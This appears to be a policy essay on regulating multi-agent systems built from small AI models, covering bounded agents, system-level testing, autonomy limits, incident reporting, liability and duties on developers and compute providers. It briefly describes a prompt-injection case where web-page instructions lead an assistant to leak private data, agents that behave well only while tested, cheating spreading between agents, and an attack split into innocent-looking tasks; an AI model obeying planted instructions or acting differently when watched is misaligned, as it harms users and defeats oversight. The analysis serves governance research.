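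Large language models have shown that one system can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Drexler had expected technology to take a different path, and thought it implausible that training one system on everything would be the best way to get both good conversation and good driving. The essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his position, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" that people can direct through structured workflows. Developers often give a general model a narrow role in this way, but the limits come from its instructions and permissions, and the model keeps its other abilities.

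In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose limiting the abilities themselves. They call an agent "bounded" if some constraint on its knowledge, design, resources or tools stops it from fully achieving a given set of goals. A bounded agent can still excel at some tasks, as a calculator is nearly perfect at arithmetic but cannot prove a theorem. In a bounded multi-agent system, designers deliberately limit each agent and control how the agents connect.

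Hyland and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that can read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages to anyone. An attacker could plant instructions on a web page that lead the assistant to send out the private data. If designers divide these powers among several agents and check what passes between them, the attacker has to defeat the checks as well. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system gives up some general capability per unit of compute, and that the overhead of coordination can outweigh the savings from using specialists.

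Tomašev and colleagues are concerned about patchwork AGI but think it might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulating visible interactions between agents may be more manageable than aligning the hidden reasoning of one large system. Hyland and colleagues make much the same argument. Researchers struggle to match a large model's internal activity to ideas that people understand, whereas inspectors could read messages and logs directly. People also have long experience of governing companies, markets and other groups whose members they cannot fully understand.

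### What the safety argument requires

The argument first requires that the limits on each part are real. Hyland and colleagues point out that no existing theory predicts which limits on memory or compute will remove a particular ability. The usual methods for making a model smaller are designed to preserve its abilities. A sub-threshold model is therefore not necessarily bounded in their sense, and a small general model may have a little of every dangerous skill. Some skills, such as planning and persuasion, are useful for both good and bad purposes.

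The orchestrator needs limits too, because if it has access to everything and can command every other agent, it becomes the single powerful system the design was supposed to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow powers, having several check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. This conflicts with commercial practice, since developers often get the best results by putting their strongest model in charge.

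Inspectors also need to follow what the agents do together, and a log of messages may not be enough. Copies of one model can make the same choice without communicating, and pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by observing the market. There may also be too many messages for people to read. If the 10,000 instances in the single-firm case each produce 100 tokens a second and only 1% of this goes to other instances, it would take about 1,800 people reading nonstop to keep up. The firm would need AI monitors, which might make the same errors as the agents. Visibility can also do harm. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through the same shared record that exposed it.

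Finally, agents can check one another only if they differ enough to detect different mistakes, and someone must decide which agents may join. The three running cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Single-firm case | Open-weight case | Many-owners case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part has real limits | The firm can restrict tools, but every copy has the same abilities | The individual decides | Each firm decides for its own agent |
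| The parts can check one another | Poorly, because they are copies | Partly | Probably, unless most firms use the same model |
| Someone can see all the communication | The firm | The individual | Nobody |
| Someone decides what may join | The firm | The individual | Nobody |

The firm has the most control but the least variety, while the market probably has the most variety but nobody controls it. In the open-weight case, one person could enforce every limit, but that may be the person the safeguards are meant to stop.

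When anyone can add agents to a system, restricting each agent no longer restricts what the system can do. Suppose one firm's agent can read customer records but cannot contact outsiders, and another firm's agent can send messages but cannot read the records. Each is reasonably safe alone. If a third firm links them to save time, the combined system can leak the records, even though nobody has changed either agent or broken its rules. Adding an agent can also remove a check, for example if the new agent approves work that a more careful one used to review.

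Something like this free-for-all already exists in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in early 2026 after large numbers of people began running personal agents with software called OpenClaw. Clark (2026) described it in *Into the mist* as the first collection of agents to combine large scale with the disorder of the real world. It had tens of thousands of agents, while most earlier demonstrations had tens or hundreds. Some posts were cryptocurrency scams, and others discussed security flaws in OpenClaw agents or how to move an agent from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5, which is probably below the European threshold. An owner can thus replace the model behind an agent with a very different one while keeping the agent's account.

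In 2019, Drexler warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent with goals nobody had intended, and that people might deliberately build agents with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible. He found "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, his work leaves important questions underexplored, including when people would want agents anyway and how a world of highly capable AI could fail.

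Hyland and colleagues say that a bounded system "is not the default", because networks of agents are growing around models that nobody designed to be limited or governed in this way. They hope that regulation will encourage better designs, and note that the EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on broad, general-purpose models. But the Act's compute threshold doesn't measure how carefully a model has been limited, so a developer who links several small general models with no restrictions gets the same relief from those duties as one who builds a bounded system.

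## Making the whole system the thing that is regulated

One way to bring groups of small models under stricter duties is to regulate the whole system instead of the models in it. Any such rule has to settle what triggers it, what its duties refer to, and who must carry them out. Proposals differ a great deal on these questions, and existing laws already differ on them too.

| Rule | Trigger | What the duties refer to | Who carries them out |
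|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on systemic risk | A model's training compute, or designation by the Commission | The model | The model's provider |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | The purpose of a system | The system | Mainly the system's provider |
| California SB 53 | A model above 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | The developer's frontier models and safety practices | The developer |

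The trigger for a rule, the thing inspected, and the party responsible don't have to be the same. Under a typical fire code, the number of people a building can hold triggers the rule, an inspector examines the building, and the owner pays for repairs. A law on AI could likewise use one model's training compute as the trigger and require the operator to test everything connected to that model.

Merging the questions can make a law look broader than it is. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write that California and New York have moved the trigger away from the technical object and towards the developer. This is only partly true of California, which applies its revenue test in addition to the compute test. They add that both laws focus on large developers and so may miss highly capable agents from small ones.

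### Capability that does not come from the model

The case for looking beyond models rests on "non-model gains", which are capability improvements that come from neither pre-training nor the standard training after it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses this term and describes three main kinds.

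Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. A technique called recursive self-aggregation let an open model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from what a builder adds to the finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or other agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw.

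Asset gain comes from something the developer lacks, such as classified data, a private list of software flaws or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. At that rate, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26, at least on the tasks the data cover. Few people hold such assets, but a developer cannot test their effect.

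The firm with 10,000 copies relies mostly on inference gain, and the individual with five linked models mostly on systems gain. These categories don't exactly match what the law counts, because systems gain includes fine-tuning for a narrow use, which the European method adds to the model's training compute.

Goemans and colleagues want to keep the rules for models and add rules for systems and agents. Their "system governance" would apply to a firm whose system is significantly more capable than the model underneath it. That firm would test the system for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, much as leading model developers do now. The model's developer would help by explaining which tests it had run and what those tests could not show. Most products, such as language-learning apps, would stay under existing law. Agent governance would cover how people delegate to agents and how agents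 deal with one another, through identifiers, communication standards, access limits and tests of agents in groups.

The weak point of system governance is its trigger. Moonshot AI's swarm did much better on a search test than the same model working alone, but Goemans and colleagues give no figure for judging whether such a gain is "significant". Nobody can know the gain without testing the system, so the trigger depends on the test it is supposed to require. A regulator would need to start from a simpler fact, such as which tools the system can use.

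Critics could also reply that the base model still limits what any scaffolding can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They answer that even if the most dangerous abilities remain limited to such models, non-model gains let many more people reach the level just below. In the contest, teams of a 27-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on half the tasks at the same price, which supports their answer, though only for work that a program can score.

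### Testing the system as people use it

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that shows why the setting of a test matters. The company had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the business lost money. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing only in Anthropic's offices would not have revealed these failures.

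Nugteren's brief for the Quebec research institute Mila would require providers to test interactions before release whenever they can foresee that their agents will work with others. Because nobody can test an agent against every possible partner, Nugteren suggests testing kinds of situation, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and partners with different aims. Several providers could also connect their agents in a shared sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. Nugteren cites the experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt as evidence that testing models separately is not enough. In that experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for each alone.

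*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) proposes that the testing software vary the order and timing of messages between agents, and the role each agent plays. This would probably have exposed the fault in the group-booking experiment described earlier, where agents often placed an order before reading the message that should have changed it.

Testing would continue after release. A monitor would check for events such as a lost message, a contradictory instruction or a handoff that takes too long, and each event would trigger a predefined response and new tests. This is still a research goal. The paper's literature survey found only six instances of work aimed mainly at regulation that contributed such a monitor.

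Regulators could not run many of these tests themselves. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, and the experts who led work on drafting the EU's code of practice for models wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. The AI Act also leaves unclear how the office would get the compute for large evaluations. Builders would therefore have to do most of the testing, and officials would review the results.

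### Limits on how long agents act alone

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations, proposes a trigger that uses no compute count. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, accepts that training compute predicts the risk of ordinary language models fairly well, but not of agents that plan as they run. Adding inference compute would not solve the problem, for four reasons:

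- Researchers have measured how performance grows with inference for only a few methods, and the growth depends heavily on the task and the model.
- Several parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about one another.
- It is unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store a result that another agent later uses.
- An agent that learns as it works can turn a long search into a single step, so its next run needs little compute.

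Osogami would instead limit the number of actions agents take in a row without a person's involvement. In its simplest form, the rule is:

Agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk.

Before deployment, the developer or the firm using the agent would file three things with a regulator: a list of the actions the agent may take alone, the maximum length of a sequence of actions and how the firm measures it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Developers would thus extend the limit gradually as experience accumulated. During use, the agent would count its actions and, at the limit, either shut down or consult a person.

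The evidence would be hard to collect. An agent with 20 possible actions can follow about 10^13 different sequences of ten actions, so a developer could test only a tiny sample. If n sampled runs produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Osogami also warns that some agents may recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

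For several agents, Osogami replaces the sequence with an "action graph", which records every agent's actions and how they depend on one another, and applies the limit to the size of the whole graph. Moonshot AI's later swarm, for example, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 tool calls. If 300 subagents shared 4,000 calls evenly, each would make about 13, so a limit of 100 actions per agent would never stop them. The same limit on the graph would stop the system after 2.5% of the calls. An orchestrator can count the actions. Agents without an orchestrator would have to report their actions to each other, and Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

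*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to any legal test of autonomy because an agent's autonomy "is not a 'level' or a slider". Counting actions avoids some of this difficulty, but the result depends heavily on how an action is defined, since a single call that runs a program can do as much as a thousand separate calls. Osogami lets developers choose the definition and relies on the regulator to reject bad ones. Some of the objections to inference compute also apply to counting actions, because agents can reuse one another's plans and separate parties can each stay within the limit.

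Nugteren discusses a different version for EU law, in which a high degree of autonomy would make a system high-risk whatever its purpose. The test would depend on whether agents start work without a prompt and how sensitive their tools are, so an agent that only searches the web would be treated differently from one with access to bank accounts. The European Commission could add such a category to the Act's high-risk list without new legislation by Parliament.

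### Agents from different providers

Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, is mainly concerned with agents that belong to different organisations. The brief makes nine recommendations, most of which would work through guidance and technical standards under the existing Act. Those that concern day-to-day practice are these:

| When | What providers or users would do | Who would write the rules or guidance |
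|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test interactions; document how agents behave with others and what nobody has tested | European Commission |
| At purchase | Specify requirements for identifiers, coordination safeguards and logs | AI Office and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| During use | Give agents identifiers that others can verify, and keep logs of their exchanges | European standards bodies |
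| During use | Tell people when several agents contributed to a result | European Commission |
| After an incident | Share information and investigate together | European Commission and AI Office |

Nugteren divides responsibility according to what each party knows. A model's developer knows how the model behaved in the developer's own tests, but only the firm that installs an agent knows which other agents it will interact with. That firm would therefore do most of the testing for its own setting, and it would need the developer to disclose where nobody has tested the model with other agents.

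The plan depends on cooperation between competitors, and Nugteren recommends voluntary pilots before the standards become compulsory. It also shares a gap that Gardhouse and colleagues identify in the Act. Much of an agent's power comes from third-party tools, whose suppliers are often neither model providers nor system providers. The Act mostly relies on contracts to make these suppliers share information.

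### Incidents that no single agent caused

A purchasing agent, a pricing agent and a delivery agent from three firms could together leave a hospital without a vital drug, even though each followed its instructions. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority. The Act defines such an incident as one involving "an AI system", in the singular. A provider of a model with systemic risk reports separately to the AI Office. Even if all three firms file reports, each can describe only what its own agent did, and no authority receives a full account of how the agents together caused the shortage.

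Working out which agent caused a failure is hard even with complete records. Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for these reports in 2025. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system and one event. They want it to cover failures that arise between systems and harm that builds up over many small events. Their example is a cyberattack in which state-linked attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude, so that no single task was clearly reportable. They also want users,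 researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report, since outsiders may notice a pattern that no firm's logs contain.

Nugteren would add joint investigations, with rules on when they start, what providers must share and how the AI Office coordinates them. Investigators could then combine the three firms' logs into one timeline and find, for example, that the delivery agent cancelled a shipment because of a price that was correct for only a few seconds.

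Neither reporting duty applies when the agents are not high-risk and their models fall below the European threshold. Better guidance on interactions would not change that, so to cover such systems the EU would also have to change what triggers the duties.

### Tracing actions and deciding who pays

In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan considers a chain in which company X's agent passes work to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's. A court could try three familiar approaches. It could treat X as a manufacturer that assembled a product from parts, but X's agent, rather than X, chose the parts during the job. It could hold X responsible as an employer is for a worker, but no person at X authorised Z's agent to act. Or it could treat all three companies as joint wrongdoers, but the victim would have to show what each contributed, and the systems often keep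 no record of what passed between them.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused a harm by itself. It does not settle which of several companies should pay.

Srinivasan proposes a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. An identity standard would connect each agent to its developer. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative that makes agent identity a research priority, but no law yet requires firms to use such a standard.

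Legislators would also have to choose how to divide liability. Suppose the harm comes to $1 million, a court finds X 50% at fault, Y 30% and Z 20%, and Z is bankrupt:

- Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole $1 million from X or Y.
- Under proportional liability, the victim gets $800,000 and bears the rest.
- If the law presumes that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible, X pays unless it can show that the fault lies elsewhere.

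The presumption puts the smallest burden on the victim and gives X a reason to restrict which other agents its own agents may hire. It works poorly if X is a hobbyist with no money or insurance.

Arbel and colleagues would identify each of their proposed algorithmic corporations by a unique digital certificate. The law would recognise a corporation's contracts and payments only if they carried its certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could pass on narrower permissions to others. Arbel and colleagues expect too few firms to adopt this voluntarily, so they favour requiring it by law. Certificates would work well in ordinary business, because a trading partner would refuse an agent without one. They would help much less against a group of agents that breaks into a network, since an intruder does not need a valid contract.

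### Where one system ends

All these proposals need some way to decide which agents belong to a system. In Arbel and colleagues' home-network story, even the number of AI actors is disputable. A rule that depends on that number is likely to cause disputes, and a firm could divide one system into ten to stay below a limit.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, according to the law firm Freshfields. A firm that uses one agent to read job applications, another to score them and a third to rank the applicants would have one high-risk system. Components can stay outside that system only if they are genuinely separable and do purely procedural or preparatory work. In this example, the decision about the applicant determines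 the system's boundary. A group of agents that searches for software flaws makes no decision about an individual, so this method would not show where the group ends.

The law could require people to declare an AI system's boundary so that regulators don't have to discover it, as it does when it registers a company. With algorithmic corporations, the system would be everything acting under the corporation's certificate. A regulator could keep developers from artificially splitting a system by counting systems under common control together, much as California adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own.

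Different rules can also draw the system's boundary in different places. For a safety test, the boundary should include the agents that depend strongly on one another. For liability, it can follow the chain of handoffs that led to the harm, which investigators can establish afterwards from the logs. The objection is therefore more serious for rules that require approval in advance than for those that apply after an incident.

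### Approving something that changes every day

An orchestrator may create new subagents for each job, and the firm may replace a model or add a tool at any time, so a regulator has no finished product to approve. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that affects compliance and that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour can also drift while it runs. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace that drift.

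A regulator could approve a range of configurations instead of one. The approval might allow up to 10,000 copies of a named model, with permission to read customer records but not to send money. Exceeding 10,000 copies or adding access to payments would require new tests, but ordinary daily changes would not. The range has to include the number of agents because Flint and colleagues found that a larger group can settle on a different choice from a smaller one.

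This does not cover outside changes. If another firm updates its agent, a system can behave differently even though the system's owner has changed nothing. The events proposed in *Beyond Component Testing* would catch some of these cases, and regular retesting would catch others. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to rely less on one-off reports and more on ongoing information about how agents behave.

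### Runs that nobody connected

Suppose 1,000 people who do not know one another each give the same agent the same kind of task, and each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a harmful shortcut. The chance that at least one run finds such a shortcut is about 63%.

Osogami raises this possibility as an objection to inference thresholds, but it affects every rule that applies to systems. Each person's system is separate and fairly safe, so nobody is in a position to add up their compute or actions. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information firms already file, which might at least reveal that many incidents involve the same agent. To prevent the harm, the developer has to reduce the risk of a single run, so in this case it is better to regulate the model, or the agent as its developer ships it, than the whole system.

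### Small builders and ordinary businesses

Testing could cost a small company more than building its system did. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. That costs $30,000 at $10 a run, but $1.5 million if each run occupies a large team of agents for a day and costs $500.

Goemans and colleagues would exempt most builders by covering only systems that add significantly to the model's abilities, but a builder may have to test its system to find out whether it is exempt. Exempting small firms altogether would recreate the gap that Gardhouse and colleagues found in the American laws. It might be cheaper to let the company that supplies a common scaffold test it once, and to let customers rely on the result if they stay within the approved range.

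The European Commission's draft gives some support to the worry that rules for systems will cover every business that uses AI. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. Vague marketing could therefore bring a harmless office assistant made of several agents under the strict rules, while a system sold only to find software flaws might fall outside them.

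A law could narrow its scope by requiring two conditions together. For example, it could apply only to systems that take long sequences of actions without supervision and also have access to money, passwords or other people's computers. Most businesses that use agents to summarise documents would not be covered. A coding team's agents might well be, and asking for more care there is reasonable.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the broader objection that rules beyond the model level are premature and would spread regulators too thinly. They argue that if regulators wait until model-level rules fail, nothing will be prepared to replace them, though they don't claim that all their proposals are ready. Their argument supports pilots and shared standards better than it supports a licensing system that regulators lack the staff to run.

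### Which cases the proposals reach

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of agents into three groups, according to the rules that bind all the agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules. In the third, the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. From each group to the next, more of the available controls lie outside any one organisation's reach. The single-firm case belongs to the first group. The many-owners case belongs to the second if the fifty firms trade on a platform with rules, and to the third if they don't. The individual in the open-weight case is harder to place, because the framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents.

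| Proposal | Single-firm case | Open-weight case | Many-owners case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the system as deployed | Reaches it; the firm can test all its copies together | Only if the individual cooperates | Partly; firms can test sample groups, but not the whole market |
| Limit on autonomous actions | Reaches it if the firm counts across all copies | The individual can remove the counter | Only if the agents report their actions to one another |
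| Incident reports that cover interactions | After harm, if the law covers the system | Outsiders would probably have to report | Suits it well, if investigators can combine the firms' logs |
| Identifiers and handoff logs | Add little about who is responsible, but help explain failures | The individual can remove them, though other services could refuse unidentified agents | Connect each action to a firm |
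| Liability rules | The firm is the obvious defendant | Useful if the victim can find the individual and the individual can pay | Decide how the firms share the cost |

Rules for whole systems work best when one firm runs all the copies, a case that compute thresholds miss completely. That firm keeps the logs and can stop the work, so it can carry out almost any of these duties. The rules still need a trigger, and a limit on the total number of unsupervised actions would distinguish one copy from 10,000.

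When the models have many owners, advance approval is unrealistic unless a platform controls who may join. Identifiers, shared logs and joint investigations are more promising because they don't require anyone to understand the whole market beforehand. They would probably do more to reduce repeated failures than to prevent the first one.

Nearly all the proposals are hard to apply to open-weight models. *Mind The Gap* argues that someone who puts an open model into an agent loop and connects it to a live database has changed the system so much that the Act's distinction between provider and user breaks down. The Act partly addresses this, because a person who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties. That may work for a company that builds a recruitment tool from five downloaded models and sells it, but it will hardly restrain someone who links the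 same models at home to attack a network, because that person is unlikely to file a safety report, keep honest logs or leave an action limit switched on.

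## Placing duties on developers and compute providers instead

A regulator who cannot determine which models belong to a group could place the duties on a company instead. Companies have registered names and accounts, and they change more slowly than AI systems. The main candidates are companies that develop the most advanced models and companies that rent out the computing power that models run on.

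### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues for regulating large developers. Under this proposal, the law would cover a firm based on a characteristic of the firm itself, such as its spending on AI research, and the firm's duties would cover all its risky activities. The law could still require tests of particular models, but no model would have to cross a compute threshold first.

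One of their arguments is that regulation should not assume that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They point to small models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train but matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding. They have no experiment to settle whether such groups are less dangerous, and the later contests between small and large models suggest that the answer depends largely on whether a program can score the work.

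Two models from one developer may also pose serious risks together that neither poses alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous, non-public biological data interacting with a much weaker model that has some. Assessing each model separately would miss this risk, but a rule for the developer could require it to consider everything it holds.

Regulating the firm would also avoid some of the arguments about where one system ends and another begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers regularly report whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or running. Between reports, developers would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. This would cover new ways of connecting old models as well as new models, so the law would not need to define a "new model".

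Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole institution because its products depend on how it behaves, and a failure in its processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, American law regulates drugs mainly as individual products, because little that a manufacturer does after shipping a drug can make it more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a widely used AI service is more like a bank's product, because its developer has to keep monitoring it and defending it against new attacks.

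The comparison works well for a firm that runs its own models. It is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Supervising the developer would do little about what others build with them.

### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is an illustration, and they also suggest counting spending on compute alone. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading firms and their budgets change more slowly than the models. A spending trigger would also exempt small companies. By their estimate, only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

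A rough calculation shows how much the trigger could leave out. Suppose an A100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its rated speed. The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would then cost:

9.7 × 10^24 / (0.4 × 312 × 10^12 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $43 million

A developer could complete 23 runs of this size in a year before they cost $1 billion. Salaries and experiments would count too, so the real number would be lower. Even so, a developer could probably produce a strong model just below the European threshold without reaching the spending trigger.

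### Criticisms and replies

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few weeks before the Carnegie paper, a working group advising California's governor criticised triggers based on a firm's size. The group points out that small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are fairly small by measures such as headcount. A size test might also catch a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

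Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger largely avoids the last two problems because it counts only spending on AI development. A supermarket chain with a small AI team would not be covered, and a leading AI company could not escape the law by having few employees. The trigger could still miss a developer that produces strong models cheaply.

The working group also recommends asking when a quantity becomes known, how easily people can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. Spending can be known early, since a firm sets its budget before it trains a model. Measuring it is harder, because accountants would have to decide how much of the cost of a shared data centre or an engineer's salary to count as AI research. Outsiders could check the result only if the firm's accounts listed that spending separately.

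The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on an earlier draft, raises a more basic objection, that the distinctive challenges of advanced models come from the models themselves and not from their creators, who vary considerably. Ball and Ramakrishnan take nearly the opposite view, that safety often depends mainly on the systems and processes around a model. The two views seem right about different risks. Knowing a developer's budget is little help in judging what someone can do with a downloaded model. When a firm runs thousands of copies, however, it matters how carefully the firm supervises them, and training compute is a poor guide to that.

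Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise and answer the objection that a developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion. They reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such an attempt would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, but admit that for everything else they "do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of firms made the dangerous models, separate rules could cover those firms. Otherwise, they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They worry that strict limits on possessing or using strong models would threaten personal liberty, and doubt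 that such limits would work without close international cooperation. This gap matters for sub-threshold systems because their builders will often use models behind the frontier.

Supervising whole companies would also require people with the right skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours assessing a company's security and governance as well as its models. Its authors knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, and estimated that specialist organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

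### State laws that combine the two tests

The laws in California, New York and Illinois already combine a test of the model's training compute with a test of the developer's revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the three sets of definitions "materially identical" in its summary, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider mixed triggers a possible step towards regulating firms, but the effect depends on whether a law requires both tests or either one. These three laws require both for the heavier duties. If either test were enough, a law could reach a large firm even if all its models were below the threshold.

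California's legislators moved away from that option. They narrowed SB 53 by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. It has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. At the chip prices assumed above, V4-Pro's main training run would easily exceed the $5 million minimum. The 7-billion-parameter model in the single-firm case would cost about $2.8 million to train and would probably fall below the minimum.

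### Duties on companies that rent out computing power

California and New York place duties only on model developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on compute providers.

The revoked US Executive Order 14110 had a similar rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes reporting requirements for providers hosting clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. The rule suited large training runs but would have missed the single-firm case, where 10,000 copies of a small model need about one seven-thousandth of the threshold capacity.

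Providers' records could give regulators a source of information other than developers. The hardware paper found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers reported and had no independent technical way to verify them.

Under the usual proposal, which borrows from banking, compute providers would check their customers' identities (a practice called "know your customer") and record how much compute each one uses. Heim and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), suggest that providers could also help keep models secure, verify developers' reports and enforce rules.

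Ansari examines how to extend these duties from training to inference. Training runs are usually long jobs for large, identifiable customers, whereas inference involves enormous numbers of short requests, many sent by software. Banks already do something similar under anti-money-laundering rules, which operate in more than 200 jurisdictions, by checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions. Ansari takes this as evidence that such checks can work on a large scale, but notes that the system took about thirty years to develop and depends on international cooperation. Regulators also adjust the reporting thresholds over time.

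### What the records would contain

Ansari divides twenty mechanisms for governing inference into three kinds, based mainly on documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in May 2026.

| Kind | Purpose | What it would record or control | Commercial technology already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Show what a system is doing | Customer identity, tokens used, the share spent on reasoning, the region that handled the request | 4 of 6 |
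| Verification | Support claims about what happened | Signed tool calls, test results, documents the model retrieved, its visible reasoning | 4 of 7 |
| Enforcement | Limit what a system can do | Who has access, how many requests they can make, which outputs and actions to block, when to suspend service | 7 of 7 |

Commercial technology thus exists for fifteen of the twenty. Of the other five, Ansari expects two to be ready in two to three years, thinks two need longer research, and calls one speculative.

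The monitoring records would probably be the most useful for groups of small models. If the firm with 10,000 copies used a hosted service, its account would show about a million tokens a second, or 86 billion a day. The model's training compute does not reveal this activity. Signed records of tool calls could also help investigators work out what each agent did.

Companies built much of this technology for billing, preventing abuse and managing capacity, so a regulator might not be able to rely on it. For example, developers report their own test results, and none of the four companies offers cryptographic proof that the results are accurate.

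Ansari also rated how well the mechanisms would work against different adversaries. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources. None was adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer, and only three offered partial protection. The current tools are therefore better suited to supervising ordinary commercial customers than hostile governments.

All these ratings involve judgement. A second person checked the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five, but nobody else checked the ratings against adversaries.

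### The privacy cost

Inference records can reveal what individual people ask, unlike training records, which describe a company's project. Ansari compares monitoring each request to communications surveillance, and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allow monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need. Some companies already keep inference records. OpenAI retains its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's cloud service keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos.

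How much privacy customers lose depends on what a regulator asks for. A monthly total of tokens for each business customer reveals little about anyone's conversations, and might be enough to identify a firm running 10,000 copies of a model. An inspector would need to know much more about the requests to learn whether those copies were sorting invoices or searching for software flaws. A law could require totals from every provider and allow access to content only with a court order.

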